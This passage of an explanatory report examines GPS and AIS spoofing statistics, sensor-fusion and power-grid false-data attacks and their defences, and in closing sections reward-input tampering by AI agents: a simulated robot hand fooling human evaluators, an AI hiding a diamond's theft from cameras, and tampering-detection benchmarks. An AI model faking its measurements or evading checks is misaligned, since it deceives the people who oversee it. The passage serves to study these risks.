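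EconoTimes also credits ICAO with an estimate that 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month. That figure appears in OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others. The underlying data came from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services.

| Who produced the count | What it counts | Period | Total |
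|---|---|---|---|
| IATA, from airlines' reports | Jamming events | January 2023 – September 2024 | 25,756 |
| IATA, from airlines' reports | Spoofing events | January 2023 – September 2024 | 10,497 |
| IATA, from data recorded on aircraft | Losses of GPS signal | January 2023 – September 2024 | 998,073 |
| Zurich University and SkAI | Flights that received false positions | 15 July – 15 August 2024 | 41,000 |

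Most interference evidently goes unreported. The recorded data in the third row comes to about 80 signal losses per 1,000 flights, roughly a hundred times the rate in the airlines' reports. The comparison is approximate because one flight can lose the signal several times, and solar storms or reflections can also cause losses. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives lower rates from the same recording programme, 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, so the two documents' counting methods must differ. Even these lower rates are more than 50 times the rate in the airlines' reports.

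The recordings are of little use for detecting spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a signal. In February 2026, IATA was still developing a way to detect spoofing in this data. The Zurich estimate relies instead on the positions that aircraft broadcast to one another and to air traffic control. The software described in *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) looks for impossible jumps, speeds and altitudes, and keeps only false positions that several aircraft report. This removes many errors but prevents the method from detecting an attack on a single aircraft. The method also misses places with few receivers or little air traffic.

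These figures are also reported inconsistently. OPSGROUP reported that spoofing rose from about 300 flights a day in January 2024 to about 1,500 in August. It called this a 500% increase, but the increase is about 400%. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, cites the same report for a rise to more than 3,000 incidents a day, but that figure includes jamming.

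The trend after that summer depends on the measure. Felux and colleagues found that the number of spoofed flights fell below 500 a day from about September 2024, mainly because spoofing decreased in two busy areas, the Black Sea and the Middle East, where the transmitter was no longer on all day. Signal losses per 1,000 flights have roughly doubled since 2021, from 28.1 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, but hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. According to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, reported jamming was 67% higher than in 2023 and reported spoofing was 193% higher.

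So the figures that EconoTimes repeated in November 2026 were about two years old. That month, the UN's disarmament research institute held a meeting on electronic warfare, and one of its researchers described knock-on effects on humanitarian services. These counts cover only aircraft, so they don't include such effects.

### What false positions did to flights

Felux and colleagues report that GPS spoofing very rarely sends airliners far off course, and that most airliners compare GPS with other instruments and reject a false position. Smaller aircraft may rely on GPS alone, and one business jet reportedly nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission.

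The more common harm is to other systems that use the GPS position or time. For example, a ground-proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" warning when no terrain is close. Faqir counts 8,896 reports of such warnings in the same 21 months, an increase of 384%. The workgroup considered this its greatest safety concern, because crews who hear many false alarms may ignore a real one.

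Some effects last after the aircraft has left the area. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had received false signals over the Black Sea in summer 2024. One in ten was still broadcasting that its navigation accuracy was severely reduced when it reached the Atlantic. An attacker can therefore disrupt a flight thousands of kilometres beyond the transmitter's range without further effort.

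None of this has produced an obvious rise in accidents. IATA (2026) reports 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.42 in 2024 and a five-year average of 1.27. Accidents are so rare that a small increase in risk could easily go unnoticed in these rates.

### Ships at false positions

Large ships also broadcast their GPS positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched for signs of spoofing in broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They published the study in September 2026 (RNTF, *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots*, 2026).

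The researchers examined 367,000 ships. They flagged a position if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or lay more than 5 kilometres from where the ship's earlier movement would have taken it. They counted an episode only when at least 70% of the positions in a half-hour window failed one of these checks. By this standard, 2,663 ships, or about 0.7%, had at least one episode. The 17,936 episodes totalled 31,328 hours, and half lasted 40 minutes or less.

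The researchers marked a zone wherever the episodes of several ships coincided. They found 31 zones and graded 22 as showing strong evidence of spoofing. News reports, conflicts or earlier incidents supported 13 of these. The evidence for the other 9 came only from patterns in the data, such as many unrelated ships appearing to move in the same neat circle.

The study calls its totals a lower bound, because it misses small displacements, short episodes and attacks on single ships. Under looser criteria, the count rises from 902 ships to 2,297 in the Black Sea, and from 13 to 1,196 at the peak in the Gulf of Mexico. The Gulf range is so wide that the number of ships affected there is essentially unknown.

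The Gulf case is also the least convincing of the newly identified zones. It happened on a single day, 31 December, when ships seemed to jump thousands of kilometres due north, south, east or west. The researchers found the same pattern in US government data, which rules out a fault in one supplier's feed. But the count near the Canary Islands also spiked that day, so a year-end software fault on the ships should be ruled out before blaming a transmitter.

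The evidence is much stronger in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after its reported position shifted onto a false straight line. Salvage took more than five weeks and, with the disruption, cost millions of dollars. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships' reported positions had shifted onto the same line in January, at a latitude that matched to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. On 21 January, for example, the reported positions of the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 nearby ships all shifted onto it. This makes an accidental fault on the *MSC Antonia* very unlikely, but it doesn't show who was transmitting or that they wanted any ship to run aground.

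Some ship operators deliberately broadcast false positions. The study identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions whose operators had probably falsified their broadcasts, including the *Hyperion*, a tanker that carried Russian oil. The false positions are meant to deceive distant regulators and traders who rely on AIS, not the ship's own navigation or people in the port, who can see where the ship is. Switching AIS off would be simpler but carries more risk of detection, because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign.

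### Who transmits and who pays

Most transmitters that affect aircraft belong to armed forces. OPSGROUP attributes nearly all spoofing of civil aircraft to military units, which mainly want to confuse drones and guided weapons. It found no case of a deliberate attack on a particular civil aircraft. IATA also calls the military the most significant source of deliberate interference.

Intent is harder to judge in other cases. In *Interference in European Skies* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2025), Todd Humphreys argues that interference from places far from the fighting in Ukraine, such as the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive than defensive. Flight data can show roughly where a transmitter is, but not why it is being used. Aircraft around Hong Kong and Macau received false positions on 18 December 2024, the day China's president arrived in Macau. Protection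 against drones would be a natural explanation, but the data can't confirm it.

One transmitter can affect everyone within range. Felux and colleagues counted more than 3,000 flights that received false positions in Kaliningrad in about a month. Assuming a single transmitter, they found that it began to affect aircraft at a distance of around 220 kilometres. If, for illustration, the transmitter cost $300,000 a month to run, that would be about $100 per flight, and each additional flight would add no cost. The cost per vehicle doesn't fall in this way when an attacker has to target vehicles one at a time.

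An attacker pays only for the transmitter, but the costs to airlines, airports, shipowners and insurers grow with the number of victims. In 2024, interference that the Estonian government traced to Russia made the GPS-based approach to Tartu airport unusable, and commercial flights stopped for weeks until the airport had a procedure that used ground-based equipment. The grounding of one ship, the *MSC Antonia*, cost millions.

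Operating a powerful transmitter carries a large risk, because anyone can locate it by its signals and, in wartime, an enemy can then hit it with a missile. In August 2024, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea that it said Russian forces were using for spoofing. The number of affected aircraft fell, but interference continued from other transmitters in the area.

The attackers' spending is not public. The records also omit attempts that had no visible effect, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them, as one can for the traffic-sign tests. They also omit successful spoofing that was subtle enough. A ship led 3 kilometres off course would fall below the Georgia Tech threshold, and the Zurich method would miss an aircraft deceived on its own.

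### Stopping a vehicle and steering it

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco used a much simpler method to stop driverless taxis, putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They were opposing the expansion of Waymo and Cruise, the companies that ran the taxis. The taxis flashed their hazard lights and did not move until someone removed the cone.

The protesters needed no electronics and no knowledge of the software. They used the physical channel by placing a real cone on each car. Being seen is a drawback for most attackers, but it was the purpose of the protest. However, they had to walk up to every taxi they wanted to stop, whereas a transmitter reaches thousands of craft from one place.

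Stopping a driverless vehicle is easier than steering it. Designers generally want the vehicle to stop when something seems wrong, so an attacker who wants it to stop has to trigger only one of its safety checks. To steer it, the attacker has to get past all of them and keep the deception consistent from one moment to the next. A protester can therefore stop a taxi with a cone but can't use the cone to choose its destination. The roadside laser attack that made a research vehicle stop for a ghost wall was also of the easier kind.

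Most of the interference at sea and in the air also disrupts navigation without directing anyone to a chosen place. Near Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to be at an airport in Jordan. No captain would steer by that position, but the interference still deprives the ship of GPS. The *MSC Antonia* ran aground, but there is no evidence that anyone chose the location. These records can't show that directing ships or aircraft to a chosen place is rare, because a successful attempt would need small, believable errors, which the detection methods miss.

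Nearly all the affected aircraft and ships had people on board who could notice a problem, switch to other instruments or ask for help. During the first wave of spoofing over Iraq in September 2023, some crews could no longer navigate on their own, and air traffic controllers gave them headings to fly. An autonomous craft would need software that could recognise the problem and find its position another way. Felux and colleagues expect interference to do the most harm where no human is involved, but the aviation and shipping records contain almost no cases without one.

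## Whether signals tied to physical measurements cost more to fake

Outsiders have faked physical signals to give ships and aircraft false positions and to make cars stop for walls that weren't there. A physical measurement might still be harder to fake than a number in a computer's memory, and many designers who tie an agent's rewards or observations to the physical world hope that it is.

### The claim at its strongest

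Suppose a delivery robot's software stores its latest reward as the number 1, and an attacker who can write to that memory changes it to 100. This takes no more effort than changing it to 2, and the software can't detect the edit if it never compares the number with anything else.

To move the robot's apparent position five metres to the left, an attacker would have to make the satellite receiver, wheel sensors, inertial sensors and camera agree on the false position, since all of them carry information about where the robot is. The robot must also be able to reach the false position from the previous one in the time available. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second needs more than three seconds to cover five metres, so a jump of that distance within one second can't be real. Akowuah and Kong call a property like this a physical invariant, meaning that a physical system always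 has it because the system's states change according to physical laws.

The claim is therefore that an attacker who fakes one measurement must also fake many others to match it, and keep them all consistent over time. How much this adds to the attacker's costs depends on how many measurements depend on the same fact, and whether the attacker must get access to each one separately.

### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

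Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a computer can recover a system's true state although an attacker controls some of its sensors. Their model is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* · *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *C* · *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*),

where *x* is the state, *A* describes how it changes, *y* is the list of sensor readings, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds *e*, which is zero for honest sensors and can be any size for corrupted ones. The computer knows *A* and *C* but not which sensors are corrupted.

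The computer can correct for any *q* corrupted sensors if and only if every possible difference in the starting state would change the readings of more than 2*q* sensors. With *p* sensors, *q* must therefore be less than *p*/2. If at least half the sensors are corrupted, the attacker can make a false state fit the readings as well as the true one, and no calculation can distinguish them.

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle has five sensors, each of which can determine the vehicle's position along a road on its own. The true position is 100 metres, and every corrupted sensor reports 120 metres.

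| Corrupted sensors | Readings of 100 m | Readings of 120 m | Can the computer notice? | Can it recover the true position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | No | No |

With five sensors, recovery is possible when at most two are corrupted, because 5 is more than 2 × 2 but less than 2 × 3. If three are corrupted, a computer that looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors will wrongly pick the two that are working correctly.

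Detecting an attack is easier than working out which position is right. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) show in *On Redundant Observability* that the computer can detect an attack as long as the attacker controls fewer sensors than would respond to a real change of state, which here means up to four. Detection is useful to a pavement robot, which can stop and wait for help when its sensors disagree. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its crew or software needs to know the right position.

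Real sensors also have errors, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose each honest sensor in the example is accurate to within 10 centimetres and the computer averages all five readings. Lee and colleagues derive an alarm threshold that honest errors can never cross. For five sensors, it is √5 × 10, or about 22 centimetres between any reading and the average. An attacker who controls four sensors can then shift the average by up to about 32 centimetres without an alarm, which is the 22-centimetre threshold plus the honest sensor's own error of 10 centimetres. That is far less than the 20-metre lie in the table, but slightly more than the 29 centimetres of drift that puts a car on the lane line of a local road.

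The number of sensors on a vehicle can greatly overstate its protection. If all five sensors measure position along the road but only two also measure position across it, the computer can't correct even one corrupted reading of the sideways position, because that would require at least three sensors measuring it. Finding how many corrupted sensors a given system can handle can also take a lot of computation. The straightforward method that Fawzi and colleagues describe may have to examine every subset of the sensors, and each added sensor doubles the number of subsets.

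### One object in front of honest sensors

The theorem limits what an attacker can do by corrupting sensors, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who changes what the sensors measure. If one altered object leads the software behind all five sensors to the same wrong conclusion, *e* is zero and the readings agree, so the computer has no disagreement to detect.

Researchers have designed objects whose shapes hide them from camera and LiDAR at the same time. Cao and colleagues reported in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) that their attack, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues review, succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and several fusion programs. They also printed such an object and recorded it with real sensors, but it caused collisions only in a simulator.

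A camera and a LiDAR are independent in that they use different physical signals and break down for different reasons. They are much less independent when they face an unusual object, because both measure the same surface and both pass their data to neural networks that learned from ordinary traffic. A sensor that responds to some other property of the object, as radar might, could disagree with the other two, though an attacker could then look for a shape that misleads all three.

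Fusion can also fail when only one sensor is corrupted, because most fusion programs weight sensors by how reliable they seem at that moment instead of following the majority. Suppose a car combines a satellite position with a typical error of 1 metre and a LiDAR position with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The standard weights are proportional to one over the square of the error, so the LiDAR counts 100 times as much, and a false satellite position 10 metres from the true one moves the combined estimate by only about 10 centimetres. Where the LiDAR's error also rises to 1 metre, the same false position moves the estimate by 5 metres.

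Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested the common belief that sensor fusion defeats satellite spoofing. They found moments when the false position took over the combined estimate of a production-grade fusion program. On six recordings from real drives, their attack would have taken the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts. They calculated this from recorded data, so nobody had to keep a transmitter aimed at a moving car, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider the main difficulty in practice.

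### The security index and the power grid

Electricity networks provide the best-developed test of the claim, because control centres have long checked their measurements against the laws of physics. Thousands of meters may report power flows and voltages. A program called a state estimator finds the grid state that best fits the readings, and a bad-data detector raises an alarm if the readings are too far from that fit. If one meter fails, its reading conflicts with its neighbours' and the detector usually catches it.

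Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the layout of the grid can choose false readings that fit a different but physically possible state. The detector misses them because they obey the same equations as true readings. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, changing one chosen part of the estimated state to a specific false value usually required falsifying readings from 10 meters, less than 1% of the total.

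The security index of a measurement is the smallest number of measurements, including that one, that an attacker must alter to change it without being detected. Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks*, illustrate the index with five measurements of three unknown quantities, here called *a*, *b* and *c*.

| Measurement | What it measures, ignoring its overall sign | Security index |
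|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* + *b* | 2 |
| 2 | *a* | 3 |
| 3 | *a* | 3 |
| 4 | *a* − *c* | 1 |
| 5 | *b* | 2 |

Only measurement 4 depends on *c*, so falsifying it changes the implied value of *c* without contradicting the other measurements. Faking *b* requires changing both measurements 1 and 5, while faking *a* always requires changing measurements 2 and 3 and at least one other. Under the usual redundancy test, measurement 4 has no backup and the other four are redundant, so the test doesn't show that measurements 1 and 5 are easier to falsify than 2 and 3.

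Computing the index is NP-hard in general, but Hendrickx and colleagues found a fast method for grids that measure the flow on every line and the power entering or leaving every node. It took 29 seconds for a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. Later researchers extended the index to systems that change over time, counting the motors and valves an attacker must control as well as the sensors. Computing that version requires exact numbers for the system, which makes it impractical for large control systems, according to *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025).

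Laboratory tests on real control-room software support the theory. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010), the researchers fed the software false data for an imaginary grid with 14 substations. When they altered only the reading for one power line, the bad-data detector removed it once the error exceeded about 30 megawatts. Altering seven readings together triggered no bad-data alarm for errors of up to 150 megawatts, more than half the line's normal rating of 260 megawatts. At 200 megawatts, the software could no longer produce an estimate of the grid's state.

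The consistency check therefore raised the number of readings an attacker had to falsify from one to seven, but an attacker who falsified all seven could introduce a much larger error. The seven readings came from five substations. Since all the readings from a substation usually pass through one unit, the researchers point out that five break-ins would be enough. If a single computer handled all seven readings, one break-in would be enough. The number of places an attacker has to reach is therefore a better guide to the difficulty of an attack than the number of measurements.

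Operators might still have noticed the attack, because another part of the software warns about what would happen if equipment failed, and its warnings rose from 2 to 27 as the false error grew to 150 megawatts. The attacker also needed detailed knowledge of the grid, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) still describes this information as well protected, and studies how far an attacker can get without it.

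Adding meters raised the index in the study by Teixeira and colleagues, but an attacker could still falsify every measurement they could falsify before. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) proves that securing a well-chosen set of existing meters, by contrast, makes undetected false data impossible for whatever part of the state the operator wants to protect, because any consistent set of false readings would have to change the reading of a secured meter.

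### Checking a vehicle against its own motion

Grid operators compare readings taken at the same time. A vehicle's software can also compare each reading with the value predicted from the vehicle's last known state and commands. If the vehicle was standing still and its motors received no command, a reading that shows rapid movement is probably wrong.

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) tested such a check on a small wheeled robot with three sensors. As long as at least one sensor was uncompromised, the check wrongly raised or missed an alarm less than 1% of the time on average and detected attacks in an average of 0.4 seconds. It also identified which sensors were false, even when two of the three were. The limit of fewer than half didn't apply here because it covers every possible attack on a system whose starting state is unknown,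 whereas the robot's software already had an estimate of its position and the researchers tried a particular set of attacks.

An error rate below 1% can still be a nuisance. If a robot ran ten such checks a second and 1% gave false alarms, it would have 360 false alarms an hour. The designer can reduce them by tolerating larger differences between prediction and measurement, but this also lets an attacker falsify measurements by more without being detected. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) describes the same trade-off for self-driving cars at junctions, where a low threshold leaves fewer undetectable attacks but causes many false alarms in realistic noise. A more accurate model of the vehicle helps reduce both undetectable attacks and false alarms. In *SAVIOR* (2020), Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues built more robust physical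 checks into two widely used open-source controllers, one for aircraft and one for ground vehicles, and report that the checks were effective.

These checks are worst at detecting slow changes, because the laws of motion rule out a sudden jump but permit a gradual drift, which real vehicles also show. Suppose a check compares movement over short intervals and tolerates a difference of 0.1 metres per second. A false position that drifts at 0.09 metres per second never triggers it, and after a minute the error is 5.4 metres.

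An outside reference can catch the drift. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) compares the satellite position with one calculated from communication networks. Adding inertial sensors improved detection by up to 7% on one dataset and 32% on another, and helped most when the false position moved away quickly. Shen, Luo and colleagues used painted lane lines as the reference, since a car whose camera shows it in the middle of its lane can't also be leaving the road. On recordings from real drives, the check detected every attack of the strongest known kind against fused positions and raised no false alarms. The check needs visible lane lines, and an attacker who also put false lines on the road would falsify both sides of the comparison.

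### Sensors that test their own signal path

Sensors that send out a signal and measure what comes back can check that the returning signal is their own. In *PyCRA* (2015), Shoukry and colleagues had such sensors stop transmitting at random moments. Any signal that arrives during the silence must come from somewhere else. The method detected attacks on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed. The pulse fingerprints in some newer LiDARs follow a similar principle.

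An attacker can defeat this protection by quickly detecting when the sensor stops transmitting and then stopping too. Shin and colleagues raised this objection in *Sampling Race* (2016), arguing that the defender must sample the signal much faster than the attacker to be safe, which makes the sensor more expensive. Cameras and microphones can't use the method because they don't emit a signal. It also doesn't help against a mirror, because the reflection stops when the sensor stops transmitting.

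### Authenticated satellite signals

A satellite receiver also sends nothing out, but the satellites can sign their messages. Europe's Galileo system began doing so as an operational service in July 2025, under the name Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It is free to use and works like this:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, which includes its orbit and clock corrections, with a short code computed from the data and a secret key.
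2. Some seconds later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver confirms that the key is genuine by tracing it back to one that Galileo's operators have digitally signed, then checks the code.

A forger needs the key to compute a valid code, but by the time the key is public, receivers no longer accept new codes made with it. To invent a satellite message, the forger would therefore have to break the cryptography, and a more powerful transmitter would not help with that.

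The receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of messages, but the signature covers only their content. An attacker can therefore still shift the calculated position by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. The receiver can detect long delays if it has a trustworthy clock, which it also needs for the key check. Authentication does not protect against jamming.

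A receiver must also support the service. European rules require the newest tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been driving and where, to do so. Many receivers in aircraft, ships and cars are older than the service, and the open civilian GPS signals had no comparable protection when the service began. The signatures can therefore have had little effect so far on the interference counts from aviation and shipping.

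### When the agent itself does the faking

Unlike an outside attacker, an agent that learns from measurements is already inside the system these defences protect, and it may have a reason to falsify the measurements. *Environmental goals*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watching the plate presses a reward button whenever an apricot appears there. The designers want the apricot on the plate, but training favours whatever gets the button pressed.

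While the agent can do little except move fruit, the measurement matches the real outcome. Once it can do more, it might make an easily made fake apricot that fools the observer, or take control of the button. It will prefer a false measurement whenever that is easier to produce than the real outcome. This is reward-input tampering, and linking the reward to a physical measurement doesn't remove the incentive to do it.

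In a simple case OpenAI reported in 2017, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it seemed to grasp an object better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera image was accurate and the evaluators honestly judged what they could see, but from a single viewpoint, appearing to grasp the object was easier than grasping it. The researchers then added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

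A second camera at a right angle would also have exposed that trick, which is the redundancy argument again. But whether an agent does better by faking depends as much on the effort of the real task as on the number of sensors. Suppose faking each of five independent sensors takes 10 steps, so a complete fake takes 50. An agent will then do a 30-step task but will do better by faking a 500-step one. Adding ten more sensors would raise the fake to 150 steps, still far below 500. The fake would take fewer steps if the agent could put one screen in front of several cameras.

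More ambitious tasks give an agent more reason to fake its sensor readings, because the real outcome gets harder to achieve while the effort needed to fake a given set of sensors stays about the same. For some tasks, faking the readings is harder than achieving the real outcome. An agent guarding something that is already safe, for example, can often get full reward by doing nothing. But its task gets harder if it has to defend against increasingly clever thieves.

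Adding a sensor to detect tampering doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the agent may eventually be able to interfere with that sensor too. Arbital suggests an experiment in which, during early training, a warning signal goes off whenever the agent earns a reward by faking. Researchers would then switch the warning off, give the agent new ways to fake rewards, and see whether it had learned to avoid faking in general.

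### Asking the agent what it knows

Bill Hibbard's remedy for reward-input tampering relied on what the agent believes about the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center started from a similar idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Their hypothetical AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. It could let a thief take the diamond and put a picture in front of the camera, so that every image still showed the diamond in place. The AI's internal model would still contain the fact that the diamond is gone, so the problem is how to train the AI to report it.

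Suppose people train the AI to answer questions, using cases where they know the answer. The AI could do well either by reporting what it believes or by predicting what a person would conclude from the camera images. Both strategies give the same answers in every case that people can check, so the training data doesn't favour the honest one. They differ only when the images are misleading, which is when people need the AI's answer. More sensors make such cases rarer, but the two strategies remain indistinguishable in all the others.

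*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduces four text datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether an outcome occurred. In some examples every measurement is positive because the outcome occurred, and in others because something tampered with the measurements. A detector must tell the two kinds apart, given access to a language model that can predict the measurements accurately. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the highest possible performance.

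Later results are encouraging but mixed. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer. A detector of unusual internal activity flagged the wrong answers with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many such detectors on similar models. Some worked very well on certain tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

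A detector with a score of 0.95 can still raise many false alarms if tampering is rare. It might catch 85% of tampered cases and wrongly flag 10% of honest ones. If one case in a thousand involved tampering, people would investigate more than 100 honest cases for each tampered one they found.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels and colleagues trained a model to find several rules that all fit the clean examples but disagree about new ones, so that one of them might track the real outcome. On the tampering benchmark, this method did about as well as earlier ones, even though it didn't use the measurements that might be false. All these experiments use text, and the models were ones that researchers had trained to have a known flaw. It is still unknown how well the methods would work on an agent that had learned to deceive real cameras.

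### Three protections credited to physics

A measurement can be hard to fake because the sensors are independent, because the readings are authenticated, or because the attacker has to be present. These protections fail in different circumstances. Independence and authentication work just as well for numbers in software, although people tend to credit physics when a measurement is hard to fake.

| Protection | What an outsider must do | What the agent itself must do | Does it also work for numbers in software? |
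|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Deceive enough of them together, or find one object that misleads them all | The same, though its own actions may affect several at once | Yes, if separate machines compute the score |
| Authentication | Obtain a key, delay a genuine signal, or change what the sensor measures | Change what the sensor measures | Yes, with signed records |
| Need to be present | Go there, or get within range | Little more if it has a body there, a lot if it is only software | Rarely, since remote access is usually enough |

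A company can store a reward on three separately run computers and accept it only if at least two agree, which is the same kind of majority vote that a vehicle with three position sensors uses. Atinafu and Cohen kept a clean copy of the scoring program outside the agents' workspace, which also provided separation without relying on physical measurements. The number at the start of the argument was easy to edit because it lacked these protections.

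Authentication confirms where data came from and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the scene it records was genuine. A camera that signs every image will put a valid signature on a picture of a fake apricot. This limitation matters less for a grid meter, because changing the actual flow through a power line is much harder than changing a message about it.

Only the need to be present is mainly specific to the physical world, and how much it hinders tampering varies greatly, as traffic cones and long-range transmitters showed. It doesn't hinder a robot whose reward comes from a camera in the same room, because the robot is already there.

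Sensors turn physical measurements into numbers, so an attacker who breaks into the computer behind the sensors can edit all the readings together and use the vehicle's own physical model to keep them consistent. If a whole fleet gets its software from one server, an attacker who breaks into that server could falsify measurements in thousands of vehicles without going near any of them.
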